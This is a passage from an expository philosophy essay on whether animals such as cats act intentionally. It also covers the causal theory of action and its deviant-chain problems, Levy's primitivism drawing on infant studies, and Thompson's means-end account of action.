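An action can also be unintentional under a description without harming the agent. Richter imagines using a cash machine that is the nearest one and also the second ever installed in the city. He intentionally uses the nearest machine, but he doesn't intentionally use the second one ever installed, because he doesn't know that it was. The machine's history doesn't stop him from getting the money.

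Gustafsson could say that he is talking about what is good for the kind, and that individuals often go wrong. Perhaps dogs like chocolate because rich food was usually good for their ancestors. Even if that is true, it explains why dogs have such tastes, not what this dog is after now. If this dog's tastes were unusual, we would have to look at the dog rather than its species to find out what it was after.

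Castañón Schroder defends a related view, that we can't ascribe intentions to an animal by observation alone and must rely on a judgement about its form of life. He borrows a comparison from Michael Thompson's work on the concept of life. A chameleon changes colour for camouflage or to signal to others, while some amphibians do so mainly to regulate their temperature. Someone who only watched the colours change wouldn't know which purpose the change served. Similarly, a person who had never come across a cat might mistake its stillness near a bird for fear.

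He is right that what we can see depends on what we know about animals of that kind. But knowing how cats behave is different from knowing what is good for them. Anyone who has lived with dogs expects a dog to go for the chocolate, whether or not they believe it will harm the dog.

Castañón Schroder also says that an animal's action gets its unity from *our* judgements. This claim is again open to Gustafsson's complaint about fiction, because predators were presumably stalking their prey long before anyone existed to make judgements about them.

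### Looking and seeing

Richter thinks we should first look at what the animal does. Suppose a bird flies to a twig, moves along it until it reaches some seed, and starts pecking. The seed is the bird's end in two senses, because the bird stops there and because the seed is what it was after. We don't need a theory of what is good for birds to see this. Anscombe seems to have had something similar in mind when she justified saying that the cat was stalking by pointing to its eye.

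Anscombe took much the same view of people. Frey (2023) notes that, for her, we can typically observe one another's intentions in acting and ask for clarification when we are uncertain. We can't ask animals, and this matters in the harder cases. Richter accepts that if a sea-eagle started pecking at seeds, we might need some biology to work out what it was doing.

Watching an animal can mislead us even when the case seems easy. It took experiments to show that some mice pressed levers out of habit, and that the running of Hershberger's chicks depended little on whether it got them food.

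How we know which description is right is a different question from what makes it right. Richter's answer mainly addresses how we know, and it is the best of the three answers to that question. For what makes the description right, we can return to the idea behind the experiments, that a goal shows in what the behaviour depends on. The bird would have landed on another twig if the seed had been there, but it would have landed in the same place without the bird-lime. Its landing therefore depended on the seed and not on the lime, whether or not anyone was watching.

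This won't settle every choice between descriptions. If the bird would peck just as eagerly at pale grit, there may be no fact about it that favours saying it was pecking at seed over saying it was pecking at small pale things. To that extent Moran and Stone have a point, since we choose the words, but the bird's behaviour leaves us only a small range of descriptions to choose from.

### Does "intentional" mean the same for people and animals?

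Richter finds nothing in the bird-lime passage to suggest that animals have a different kind of intention from ours. On his reading, the difference is that people can express their intentions and animals can't. Gustafsson thinks that Anscombe recognised two kinds of intention, even though the word "intention" isn't ambiguous.

Donald Gustafson, a different philosopher with almost the same surname, suggested in 1971 that we first learn to talk about the intentions of people, who tell us what they are doing, and then extend the idea to animals by observing them. Aucouturier replies that we don't infer that the cat is stalking, and cites Anscombe's remark that we "naturally" ask why it is slinking like that. Even if we do learn in that order, this wouldn't give "intention" a second sense. A child may learn the word "asleep" by hearing it used of her baby brother and then apply it to the cat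 with the same meaning.

Boyle holds that reason transforms animal life and doesn't just add one more ability to it. On this view, animal and human action can differ in kind and still have something in common. A woman and a cat may both pursue a goal, but pursuing a goal takes a different form in the woman. Marcus quotes Boyle as reserving the word "intentionally" for this rational form, in which a creature knows what it is doing because it uses its power to determine which ends are worth pursuing.

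One difficulty for Boyle is that people do some things on purpose without considering what is worth pursuing. In a 1982 lecture, Anscombe separated "human actions", which are under the command of reason, from other acts of a human being, such as idly stroking one's beard. It is hard to see what reason has transformed in the beard-stroking. Marcus rejects the suggestion that such acts are just like an animal's, partly because it wouldn't solve the general puzzle about animal intention. It wouldn't, but that doesn't show that reason has transformed idle acts too.

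Hurley defends a thinner sense of having reasons, in which animals can have them, and this gives a different ground for doubting Boyle's restriction. Boyle may have described something that only people do, but that doesn't justify reserving the word "intentionally" for it. If he only proposes to use the word more narrowly, we still need a word for what the cat does when it stalks on purpose.

### Marcus on intentions that wait

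Marcus accepts that reason transforms action but denies that only people act intentionally. He even thinks that the cat has practical knowledge. The cat slinks when it could have scrambled, and it keeps out of the bird's line of sight, because it is stalking. To act in the light of a fact, one has to know that fact, so the cat must know that it is stalking. Marcus contrasts the cat with the heart's right ventricle, which pumps blood into an artery to get it to the lungs but doesn't know that it is doing anything. He points out that Anscombe says only that the cat can't *express* knowledge of its own action, so the cat could still have some.

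Aucouturier disagrees, at least about the dog at the door, whose knowledge she says is not practical knowledge. Marcus's conclusion also seems hasty. The cat must know where the bird is and want to catch it, and that may be enough to explain why it keeps low, without its also knowing that it is stalking.

For Marcus, the real difference between human and animal intentions is that a human intention can exist apart from behaviour. A person can decide to catch a mouse but do nothing about it until tomorrow, or change her mind before doing anything. A cat intends to catch a mouse only while it is doing something to catch it. Marcus counts waiting and hiding as doing something, and a cat that someone is holding back may show its intention by struggling. He explains the difference by saying that human intentions are judgements that something is to be done, and that judgements last when we aren't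 thinking about them.

Marcus thinks it follows that people can act against their own aims in a way that animals can't. He describes Alan, a graduate student who must submit his dissertation in the morning to get the job he has always wanted. At three o'clock, in despair, Alan pours a pot of coffee over the laptop that holds the only copy. He still has his aim and knows what it requires, but he has lost sight of both. According to Marcus, a cat can't do this. If it believes that it has to slink to catch the bird and doesn't slink, it isn't trying to catch the bird. It may waver between two aims, but it can't keep one in the background while it acts on the other.

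Animals may be less tied to the moment than this. The apes that kept a tool overnight apparently still intended to use it after they had slept, and this kind of persistence is much of what Marcus thinks judgement explains in people. He could say that taking the tool was already part of carrying out the intention, so the intention never existed apart from behaviour. But it would still have lasted through a night in which the apes did nothing about it. Marcus says he is distinguishing two forms of agency, and that some animals may turn out to have the same form as us.

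Hershberger's sidestepping chick is awkward for Marcus too, because it still chased its food away whenever it lowered its head in the wrong place. We would say of a person who did this that she still wanted the food but had lost sight of how to get it. Marcus might reply that the chick briefly stopped believing that it had to sidestep, or that the chase wasn't intentional. He would need evidence besides his theory for either reply.

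Human intentions may also be less separate from behaviour than Marcus supposes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* reports that Moran and Stone take Anscombe to hold a process view, on which to intend to do something is already to be in the process of doing it. That would bring our intentions closer to the cat's, but some difference would remain, because a woman can intend to visit her sister on Thursday before she has taken any step towards doing so.

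"Intentional" need not have one sense for people and another for animals. People can intend to do something later, and they can say what they intend. But a woman creeping up on a bird to photograph it and a cat creeping up on it to catch it are both doing one thing in order to do another, and both are guided by what they perceive. Marcus takes these shared features to be why we call both actions intentional.

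They don't amount to a definition, though. When a woman sees an insect flying at her face and blinks, she protects her eye by closing the lid, and she does so because of what she sees. We can ask why her eye closed and say what the movement was for, but she didn't blink on purpose. We could exclude the blink by saying that she wasn't *trying* to protect her eye, but then we would have to explain what trying is.

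## Does causation by mental states define intentional action?

On the causal theory, behaviour is intentional when mental states such as desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. The woman who blinked at the insect was merely reacting, on this view, because no desire or belief made her blink. If she had swatted it instead, she would have acted on purpose, because she would have moved out of a desire to drive it away and a belief that swatting would work.

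The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal theory as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action. Davidson gave it its modern form in 1963, arguing that a desire and a belief cause the action. Many later causal theorists prefer to treat intentions as the cause. Michael Bratman argued that a man may want clean teeth and believe that he needs a dentist to get them, yet not move towards the dentist until he intends to go. In what David Velleman called the "standard story", the desire and the belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement.

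The causal theory doesn't require the agent to state a reason, so a cat can count as acting intentionally. Wanting a bird and seeing where it is may together cause the cat to creep across the lawn. Davidson would have excluded the cat because he denied that animals have beliefs, but a causal theorist can appeal to perception instead of belief. The man who lost his speech after a stroke can also act intentionally on this theory. If someone could complete the theory, it would be a reductive analysis that covers both people and cats.

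### Which reason did he act on?

When Davidson was writing, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein denied that reasons are causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas a person signals a turn intentionally only if they want or intend to signal one. Davidson replied that this confuses events with our descriptions of them. We can call a burn "sunburn" only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are separate things, and one causes the other.

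Davidson also had a positive argument. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes he can also get there. Suppose he went for the haircut and not for the soda. Either desire would make the trip sensible, so that can't explain why only the haircut was his reason for going. Davidson's answer is that wanting a haircut caused him to go.

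As Kietzmann (2022) explains in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to find a better way to separate the reasons an agent acted on from the reasons she merely had. The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* point out that Davidson's main argument is that there is no real alternative to treating reasons as causes. One good alternative would therefore defeat his argument.

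Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon proposed a non-causal account in 2016. In their example, Mary eats some asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. She wouldn't have eaten it if it hadn't been healthy, but she would have eaten it even if it hadn't been delicious. So she ate it for her health. They say that these facts about what she would have done depend on what her action was *for*, not on mental states causing her movements.

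The simple version of this test can fail. Suppose Mary eats the asparagus for her health, but would have eaten it for the taste if it had been unhealthy. Health is still her reason, even though she would have eaten it anyway. Löhrer and Sehon face this difficulty, but so do philosophers who explain causation itself by what would have happened otherwise. For example, a stone may break a window that a second stone would otherwise have broken.

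Causal theorists can also ask why Mary would have left the asparagus on her plate if it had been unhealthy. The obvious answer is that concern for her health moved her to eat it, which sounds like a cause. Löhrer and Sehon can insist that nothing deeper explains why she would have left it, but then they take for granted the idea of acting for a purpose, which a reductive analysis is supposed to explain. Devaluation experiments don't settle the dispute, since both sides can accept that a rat would press less if its pellets were spoiled.

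Keil observes in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that Davidson just picks the reason that gives the most plausible explanation and calls it the cause. So causation may make the haircut the reason Larry acted on, but it doesn't help us find out that it was. And even if every reason people act on is a cause, it doesn't follow that everything a reason causes is intentional.

### Completing the formula

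A reductive version of the causal theory needs that further claim. Its general form is:

> A bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if mental states S₁, …, Sₙ cause it.

Theorists name different mental states as the causes of intentional action. Some offer only a modest definition, which starts from an action instead of a bodily movement.

Davidson never claimed to have an analysis like this, though readers often take him to have offered one. As Keil reports, he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to make sense of it. He would say only that they must do so "in the right way". He thought that if we could list every condition that makes the way right, we would have a strict law that whenever those conditions hold, there is an intentional action of a certain type. But he believed that no strict laws connect the mind with behaviour, because too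 many things can interfere between what people want and what they do.

Keil calls this "Davidson's defeatism" and defends it. But Davidson's reason seems too weak for his conclusion. A law that predicted people's movements from their beliefs and desires would have to allow for every possible interference, while a definition only has to classify a movement once we know its whole causal history. Similarly, chemists can define rust without being able to predict when a particular gate will rust.

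### The climber and the pigs

The examples that worried Davidson are harder to answer. In one, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands open. His desire and belief would make sense of letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he didn't do it on purpose. This is called causal deviance, where the right mental states cause the right movement, but in a way that leaves it unintentional.

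Adding an intention doesn't solve the problem. Keil notes that we can change the story so that the climber first decides to let go, and this decision makes him lose control of his hands.

In Davidson's other example, which Keil credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted his victim dead and caused his death, but few people would say that he killed him intentionally.

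The gunman at least pulled the trigger on purpose, whereas the climber did nothing on purpose. Philosophers therefore distinguish basic deviance, in which things go wrong between the mental state and the bodily movement, from non-basic deviance, in which they go wrong between the movement and its results.

The same problem arises with animals. Suppose a cat on a wall sees a bird directly below and wants it so badly that it trembles, loses its footing and lands on the bird. The cat's desire caused it to catch the bird, but it didn't catch the bird intentionally. A causal theory that covers animals has to count an ordinary pounce as intentional but not this fall.

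### Repairs for the climber

Alfred Mele proposes that an action is intentional only if the intention is the *proximate* cause of the movement, with nothing in between. The climber doesn't meet this condition because his nerves come between his decision and the opening of his hands. The falling cat doesn't meet it either, because its trembling comes between its intention and its fall. A pouncing cat may meet it if its intention sets off the leap directly.

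But something always comes between an intention and a movement, at least signals in the nerves, so we have to say which intermediate steps are harmless. Myles Brand made a similar proposal, and John Bishop objected that a "proximate" cause may make no more sense than a "proximate" point on a line. In later work, which Keil discusses, Mele imagined agents whose motor system shuts down whenever anything interferes with its normal guidance, so the climber's accident couldn't happen to them. Mele left open whether humans are built this way. His condition also doesn't help with the pigs, because the gunman's intention may have moved his finger as directly as the condition requires.

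Christopher Peacocke, Bishop and Michael Smith instead hold that a movement is intentional only if it is sensitive to slight differences in the circumstances. Someone who drops a rope on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and might not try to drop it if he noticed a safety latch holding it to his hips. The climber's hands would have opened in the same way regardless. A stalking cat meets the condition because it changes course when the bird hops behind a bush, while the falling cat drops straight down wherever the bird goes.

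Erasmus Mayr gives a counterexample. One man can wiggle his ears, but only in one way, with no control over how fast or how far they move. Another man can't wiggle his ears, but one day he intends to, and by a fluke the intention makes them wiggle. In both cases, the ears wouldn't have moved without the intention, but a difference in its details wouldn't have changed how they moved. Yet only the first man wiggled his ears intentionally.

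It is also unclear how much sensitivity is enough. Hershberger's chicks adjusted their running to where the food cup was, but mostly not to whether running brought them closer to it. If that is enough, the standard seems low, but if it isn't, we have to explain why they were not running intentionally even in an ordinary alley, where running worked.

Harry Frankfurt thought that causal theorists should look at what happens during a movement rather than before it. An agent who acts guides the movement as it happens. Frankfurt contrasted a spider walking on its own with one whose legs a child moves with strings. In Setiya's version, a desire sets off the behaviour and then continues to guide it towards its object. The climber's desire set off his accident but did not guide it. This revised account readily includes animals, because even a spider seems to guide its legs.

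It is hard to say what guidance is. A person's pupils narrow as the light gets brighter, and something in her nervous system guides them, but she doesn't. If we add that *she* must do the guiding, we rely on something an agent does, which is what a reductive analysis has to explain. Keil warns that causal theorists can't use "guidance" or "control" without analysing it. They could analyse it as sensitivity, but then the man with the unusual ears is a problem again.

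Guidance of the body also can't distinguish the gunman from a competent assassin, because both guide their trigger fingers and neither can control the bullet after firing.

### Plans and wild pigs

Mele and Paul Moser deal with the case of the pigs by requiring that the result come about at least roughly in the way the agent planned. The gunman planned to kill his victim with a bullet, and his plan didn't include a stampede.

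This doesn't help with the climber, because his plan may simply have been to loosen his grip so that the other man would fall, and that is what happens.

An agent can also follow a plan by luck. In Mele and Moser's example, Ann, who works at a concert hall, gives blue slips to men and red slips to women without looking at the slips. One slip in her pocket for blue slips is white litmus paper, which turns blue when Harry touches it. Harry ends up with a blue slip, as Ann planned, but only by coincidence. Mele and Moser therefore add conditions about the agent's evidence, skill and reliability.

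Keil thinks we shouldn't look to plans to explain what makes a causal chain deviant. The gunman never thought about pigs, so nothing in his plan rules them out. Keil compares plans to novels. If Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact about whether she has one. Plans likewise leave most details open, including gusts of wind and pigs. Since every action includes countless unplanned details, we need some way to tell which ones make the chain deviant.

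It is less obvious that a cat has a plan. If a plan must be something the agent could put into words, the cat has none. But a plan might consist of images or something like a map, and a cat that circles behind a hedge to reach a bird seems to have some idea of the route.

### Counting how often it works

Joshua Shepherd explains guidance and planning in terms of control, and control in terms of how often an agent succeeds. Suppose a man throws a dart in a hundred slightly different situations, intending each time to hit the bullseye, and hits it 11 times. His degree of control over hitting the bullseye in situations like these is 0.11. Control therefore comes in degrees and depends on the goal and the range of circumstances.

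Shepherd uses this to explain what makes a particular success non-deviant. The agent's plan must be a cause of the success. The behaviour must match the plan about as well as this agent's behaviour normally does in similar circumstances. And the causal route from plan to behaviour must lead to that level of success often enough. He then defines intentional action, roughly, as exercising enough control to make one's behaviour match a good plan, meaning one that usually works if the agent follows it.

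This handles both of Davidson's examples, because nervousness doesn't usually make people's hands do what they had planned to do with them, and a shot that misses by a mile doesn't usually kill anyone. The falling cat is also excluded. A stalking cat qualifies easily, because plans in Shepherd's sense needn't be in words. A cat that catches one bird in ten has little control over catching birds but may have excellent control over creeping up on them.

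The account gives some odd results, which Shepherd accepts. Suppose a man wins $20 if he rolls anything except a double six with fair dice, so his chance of winning is 35 in 36. Mele and Moser deny that he wins intentionally, since he has no control over how the dice land. Shepherd replies that reliability is the most we can ask for. A good basketball player sometimes does everything right and still misses a free throw, and he can't control every detail of the shots that go in.

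A change to the climber's story causes more trouble. Suppose that whenever he intends to let go of a rope, he panics and his hands open. His intention now leads to the movement very reliably, and the result always matches his simple plan, so Shepherd's conditions seem to count this as letting go intentionally. Shepherd considers a similar case, in which an angel balanced on the head of a pin has intentions that produce random movements. Whenever the angel intends to fall, one of these movements makes it fall. Shepherd accepts that nothing deviant has happened.

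That may be right about the angel, who only wants to fall and doesn't care how, but it seems wrong about the climber, whose panic makes him lose control of his hands every time. One could reply that he has learned to use his panic, as someone might make herself cry by thinking of a dead pet. But she chooses the thought as a means, whereas the climber intends simply to open his hands and then loses control of them.

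Shepherd wants to construct a useful notion of intentional action, even if it departs from ordinary usage in places. This makes the result about the dice easier to accept. It helps less with the climber, because the theory's purpose was to separate what the climber does from what happens to him.

### Do we need a general test?

McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, argues that three well-known examples of deviance have the same fault. They violate Stephen Yablo's requirement that a cause be proportional to its effect, which means, roughly, that it should include what the effect needed and nothing more. If a pigeon pecks at anything red and we show it something scarlet, it pecks because the thing is red, not because it is scarlet. Applied to the climber, the idea is presumably that any equally upsetting thought would have opened his hands, so it made no difference that this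 one was about letting go. But a climber might be so calm that only the thought of dropping his friend could unnerve him, and if that thought opened his hands, he still wouldn't be letting go on purpose.

*On deviant causal chains* (2009), by Torbjörn Tännsjö, argues that we don't need a general criterion of deviance. That is sensible if we only want to say that reasons are causes, since we can usually recognise a deviant case. But a reductive analysis of intentional action has to be general. If we can apply it only by recognising which actions are intentional, it hasn't explained what makes them intentional.

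### Persson's reduction

Ingmar Persson's *Reasons in Action* (2019) is a book-length attempt at a reductive analysis of intentional action. In the conclusion, he says he doesn't assume that agents are a special kind of cause, or that trying and deciding are actions in some basic sense. He also doesn't rely on unanalysed intentions or desires to act, which many causal theorists treat as their starting point.

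Persson does use what he calls a "decisive desire", but he analyses it as the causal power of certain physical states together with propositional thinking (thinking that something is so). In his account of acting, something becomes a fact because of how the agent thinks of it, whereas in ordinary belief the thought is supposed to fit the facts.

This is the right kind of answer to someone who complains that explanations of intentional action always bring in trying. But "because" now needs as much explanation as Davidson's "in the right way", since the climber's hands also opened because of how he thought of opening them. Persson needs a reading of "because" that excludes this case without saying that the thought must lead to the movement in the way thoughts do when people act.

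The cat may not satisfy Persson's analysis either. If Steward is right that an animal can want and perceive things without thinking that anything is so, the cat can stalk a bird without any propositional thinking. Persson's account would then be at most an account of how people act.

### How a belief can shut the cat out

In a 2007 book, Setiya combined the causal theory with Anscombe's idea that agents know what they are doing. He required belief rather than knowledge because of Davidson's example of the man making carbon copies. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has an attitude towards her action that is partly a belief that she is doing it for that reason, and partly like a desire, because it moves her to do it.

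On Setiya's account of taking something as one's reason, the woman crossing the road sees her belief that the bakery is on the other side as part of what moves her to cross. She therefore has a belief about the effects of one of her own beliefs. This helps to explain why she can usually answer the question "Why?", but it is a demanding requirement for a cat. Even if a cat believes that there is a bird in the tree, we have no evidence that it has beliefs about the effects of that belief.

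The experiments on goal-directed action give us no reason to think the cat has such views, even unconsciously, since wanting the bird and seeing where it is would explain the same behaviour. Setiya may have described the full human form of intentional action, while animals have a simpler form. But then the special belief isn't what makes behaviour intentional, and we still have to say what does. Setiya's remark that a desire continues to guide behaviour towards its object would fit the cat much better.

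### Is the failure more than bad luck?

The encyclopedia reports that there is no agreed solution to the problem of deviance. Some philosophers think there never will be.

David Horst argued in 2015 that when people act intentionally, it is no accident that they do what they intend, and that the causal theory cannot easily explain this. The theory treats an intention and a movement as two separate things joined by an ordinary causal link. But an intention can cause a matching movement by accident, as in the climber's case. If we add a condition on the link, there may be a new case in which a movement meets that condition by accident too. Horst holds that an intention is a special kind of cause that by its nature represents its effect.

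Causal theorists can answer that ordinary causes can explain a connection that is no accident, as when a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room warms to 20 degrees. Horst's best evidence would be something like the climber who always panics, whose hands reliably do what he intends without his doing it. But that climber fails the test of sensitivity, since his hands would open just the same if the rope were sticky. Perhaps a movement must be both reliable and sensitive to be intentional.

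The man who can wiggle his ears in only one way is a problem for this combination, because his wiggling is reliable but hardly sensitive. We could require only that a movement be as sensitive as the agent is able to make it. But "able to make it" refers to what the agent can *do*, so the definition would rely on the idea we are trying to analyse. Some combination may still work, but this difficulty suggests why the repairs so often seem to need a word such as "guides", "controls" or "able", which already belongs to the language of action.

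Douglas Lavin objects to the method of asking what we must add to an arm's going up to get someone's raising it. Philosophers who ask this assume that an action breaks down into simpler parts, none of which is an action. In the causal theory, these parts are a mental state, a movement and a causal link. The theory seems to need basic actions, which an agent does without doing anything else as a means, because those are the actions it can analyse as mere movements with the right cause. Lavin doubts that basic actions exist.

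Michael Thompson developed an argument that supports this doubt. Raising an arm takes time. A woman raising her arm first raises it halfway, in order to raise it all the way. So an action that looked basic contains a smaller action that is a means to it. We can say the same about the smaller action. However finely we divide what she does, we seem to find only more actions, never a mere movement that needs a mental cause to count as an action.

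A causal theorist can accept that the smaller parts are intentional. In Mele's example, Alice intentionally takes each step as she mows her lawn, but she has no separate intention for each one, because her intention to mow the lawn is enough. One mental state can likewise guide the whole movement of an arm, including its first half. The division into smaller intentional actions may also end. When a cat takes a step, some fibres in its leg contract, but it is hard to believe that the cat contracts each of them in order to take the step. Similarly, we can divide a drop of water into smaller drops only down to a point, and water still consists of hydrogen and oxygen.

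This reply shows that Lavin's objection isn't decisive, but it doesn't supply the analysis. Some philosophers conclude that intentional action is basic and that we should stop trying to define it in terms of anything else. Sarah Paul has argued that replacing the causal theory with Anscombe's account doesn't avoid the problem of deviance. Anscombe's account also allows what an agent does to differ from what she thinks she is doing, and Paul thinks the causal theory handles this mismatch better.

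## If no definition succeeds, what can an account of intentional action say?

Without a reductive analysis, an account of intentional action can still use it to explain other things, describe the structure that intentional actions share, describe how people talk about them, or explain what people need the concept for. Philosophers have tried all four approaches, and someone who accepts one can usually accept parts of the others.

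### Taking intentional action as basic

Causal theorists try to explain intentional action in terms of mental states and movements. Primitivists treat it as basic and use it to explain other things. In *Intentional action first* (2013), the philosopher Yair Levy modelled this approach on a change in the theory of knowledge.

For a long time, many philosophers defined knowledge as true belief held for good reasons. One of Bertrand Russell's examples poses a problem for this definition. A man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, three o'clock. His belief that it is three o'clock is true and he has a good reason for it, but he doesn't know it. After Edmund Gettier published two similar cases in 1963, philosophers added conditions to the definition and their critics kept finding new counterexamples. In 2000, Timothy Williamson proposed that we treat knowledge as basic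 and use it to explain belief, evidence and assertion.

Levy thinks causal deviance undermines definitions of intentional action in the way Gettier's cases undermined definitions of knowledge. The man's belief about the time is true by luck, and the movement of Davidson's climber matches his desire by luck. If years of failed repairs to definitions of knowledge are a good reason to stop analysing it, similar failures seem an equally good reason to stop analysing intentional action. Levy then uses intentional action to explain voluntariness and the kinds of action that aren't intentional.

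Levy (2021), in *Disjunctivism about Intending*, also reports an argument by Richard Holton that intentional action has no separable mental and environmental parts. Suppose a woman intentionally calls the lift in her building by pressing the left-hand button, and a man intentionally calls the lift in his building, where only the right-hand button works, by pressing that one. If we combine her state of mind with his building, she presses left and no lift comes. Combining the mental part of one success with the environmental part of another can therefore produce a failure.

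A causal theorist can accept this. The causal theory also requires the two parts to fit together, because the intention has to bring about what the agent intends. The woman in the wrong building fails because the two parts don't fit. Holton's argument therefore counts against the view that intentional action is a mental condition plus a separate environmental one, but that view is cruder than the causal theory.

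Even some primitivists doubt the parallel with knowledge. O'Brien (2017), in *Actions as Prime*, agrees that we should take actions as basic but points out that an action has an internal relation to its success condition, while most cases of knowledge have nothing similar. When a woman knows that it is raining, it would usually be raining whether or not she knew it, but her arm's going up is not similarly independent of her raising it.

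Primitivists give up on defining intentional action, but they still have to explain some things about it. Levy (2021) proposes an account of what it is to act with an intention. Suppose a man is opening a window to let in fresh air. On the usual view, he is in a state of intending to let in air, and he would be in the same state if the window were stuck. Levy denies that the two cases share any such state, and holds, roughly, that the man is either letting in air intentionally or performing a failed version of that action. Some philosophers of perception similarly hold that seeing a tree and hallucinating one have no experience in common, even though the person can't tell them apart.

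Levy argues for this partly from actions done on the spur of the moment. When someone catches a ball that suddenly flies across her path, she catches it on purpose, but it is odd to say that she was following a plan. Bratman, who thinks of intentions as plans, suggests that she may be carrying out a general policy of protecting herself from flying objects. Levy replies that this may be the first flying object she has ever caught.

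But anyone giving an account of failed actions has to say *which* action failed. The man tugging at the stuck window is neither letting in air nor waking the neighbours, yet only letting in air is something he is failing to do. The obvious explanation is that he intends to let in air, but that intention is what Levy wanted to explain. Levy might say that we recognise a failed action as a failure of a certain kind, as we recognise a misspelling as a misspelling of a certain word. That seems true, though we usually recognise a misspelling by working out what the writer meant to write.

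Primitivists can say that the cat acts intentionally, because they set no condition that it could fail to meet. If it leaps at the bird and misses, Levy can call this a failed catching without crediting the cat with a plan. But this answer may be too easy. If two people disagree about whether cats act intentionally, telling them that intentional action is basic won't help. A primitivist can reply that people may still recognise intentional action by certain signs, even if it can't be defined. Levy's later work contains evidence about these signs.

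### What infants recognise

In *The Priority of Intentional Action*, Levy (2025) argues that the concept of acting intentionally comes before the concept of intending. He means that people must be able to recognise intentional action to recognise intentions, but not the other way round. His evidence is that children learn to recognise intentional action first.

Much of the evidence comes from looking times, as in the experiment with the jumping circle. In 1998, Amanda Woodward showed five-month-olds a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the old place and grasped the new toy than when it went to the new place and grasped the old toy, as though they had taken the first reach to be aimed at that toy. In a 1999 study, the hand just dropped backwards onto the toy, and six-month-olds showed no such difference.

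Levy accepts that recognising a goal isn't enough, since a heat-seeking missile also has a target. But infants seem to look for an agent as well. Rebecca Saxe and colleagues (2005) showed them a beanbag flying over a barrier onto a puppet stage. The infants looked longer when a hand appeared on the side where the beanbag had landed, as if they had expected it on the side the beanbag came from. They showed no such expectation when a toy train appeared instead of a hand.

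Levy uses studies of failed actions to find out when children recognise intentions, because the child can't infer the goal of a failed action from its result. In 1995, Andrew Meltzoff found that 18-month-olds who watched an adult try and fail to pull an object apart were as likely to pull it apart as those who saw the adult succeed. A later study replicated this at 18 months, but 12-month-olds copied only the successful actions. Amanda Brandone and Henry Wellman (2009) found signs of the ability at a slightly younger age. They showed infants a hand reaching over a barrier for a ball and falling short, then took the barrier away. Infants of 10 and 12 months looked longer if the hand still took the roundabout route to the ball. Eight-month-olds did so only if they had first seen a successful reach. Levy concludes that infants begin to grasp intentional action at three to six months and intention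 at about ten.

A child's concept might later change, so Levy also looks for evidence of continuity. In one study, adults used intentional language for 75% of the animated scenes in which infants had attributed goals to moving shapes, and for 13% of those in which they had not. Infants who did well at following goals at six months tended to do better at age four on questions about other people's false beliefs.

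One could object that the infants have only learned rules about movement, such as that hands usually go back to the same object. Levy replies that this explanation would need a different rule for almost every experiment, and that infants have had little chance to learn some of them.

It is harder to show that what infants grasp is *intentional* action. Levy says that they may represent it only roughly, as goal-directed behaviour by an agent. Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly, whose theory of infants' abilities Levy draws on, deny that this is enough, because they think that representing an action as intentional requires representing intentions, or attitudes such as beliefs and desires. The rough version also has two parts, a goal and an agent, so it looks more like the start of an analysis than a concept without parts. As Levy says, his argument doesn't require intentional action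 to be basic, but then the experiments support putting intentional action before intending and give little support to primitivism itself.

The order in which children acquire the concepts also does not settle what intentional action consists in. Children recognise water long before they hear of hydrogen. Levy grants that a causal theorist could fall back on this position, but replies that our concepts are useful, if imperfect, guides to the things they stand for.

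A stalking cat shows most of the signs that infants respond to, since it moves by itself and goes round a flowerbed in its way. Cartoon shapes show these signs too, but the adults who say that one shape is chasing another know that it isn't. The signs explain why people so readily say that a cat acts on purpose, but we still need something like the devaluation experiments for evidence that they are right.

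### Making an omelette

Michael Thompson and Anton Ford look instead at how an intentional action unfolds over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this approach with someone making an omelette. She decides to make one, checks what she needs, buys milk, melts the butter and breaks the eggs into the pan. We can divide this into intending, preparing and making, but on Thompson's view the divisions are largely arbitrary, and all of these are phases of one process that will end with an omelette if nothing goes wrong.

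The phases are related as means to ends. If we ask the woman why she is melting butter, she can say that she is making an omelette. If we ask how she is making an omelette, she can say that she is melting butter and is about to break some eggs. The answer to "Why?" gives the whole action that a part belongs to, and the answer to "How?" gives the parts. Ford suggests that a theory of action should start with "How?", because people who are deliberating usually know what they want to do and are working out how to do it.

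This explains why we often account for one action by mentioning another. In an example Levy takes from the psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Frank Esken, we say that Bernhard the baker gets up at three to have the bread ready by seven. We don't normally add that he intends to have it ready. It also explains how the woman can still be making an omelette while she answers the phone. Answering it doesn't help with the omelette, but it only interrupts the process, which she hasn't abandoned. If the gas then runs out and she never finishes, it is still true that she was making an omelette.

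We can also say what doesn't belong to the action. While cooking, the woman warms the kitchen and drops an egg on the floor. Neither is a means to the omelette, so neither is a phase of making it. The approach also applies to people who act for no reason. The idle finger-drummer has no further aim and can't say what his drumming is for, but he lifts each finger in order to bring it down again, so his drumming still has a means-end structure.

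A cat's stalking has this structure too. The cat crouches, creeps forward, waits while the bird looks round and then pounces, and it does the earlier things in order to do the later ones. But digestion has much the same structure, though nobody digests on purpose. The stomach churns food to break it down, and the body breaks food down to absorb it.

Philosophers who follow Thompson can answer that the agent's idea of what she is doing holds an intentional action together. The woman's phone call interrupts her cooking without ending it, because she still thinks of herself as making an omelette and this thought guides what she does next. Nothing similar guides a stomach. This answer works for people, but whether it also covers the cat depends on what it takes to have an idea of what one is doing. If it is enough that the cat sees the bird and keeps after it, the answer covers the cat. If the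 cat must think of itself as stalking, the answer covers it only if Marcus is right that the cat knows it is stalking, which is disputed.

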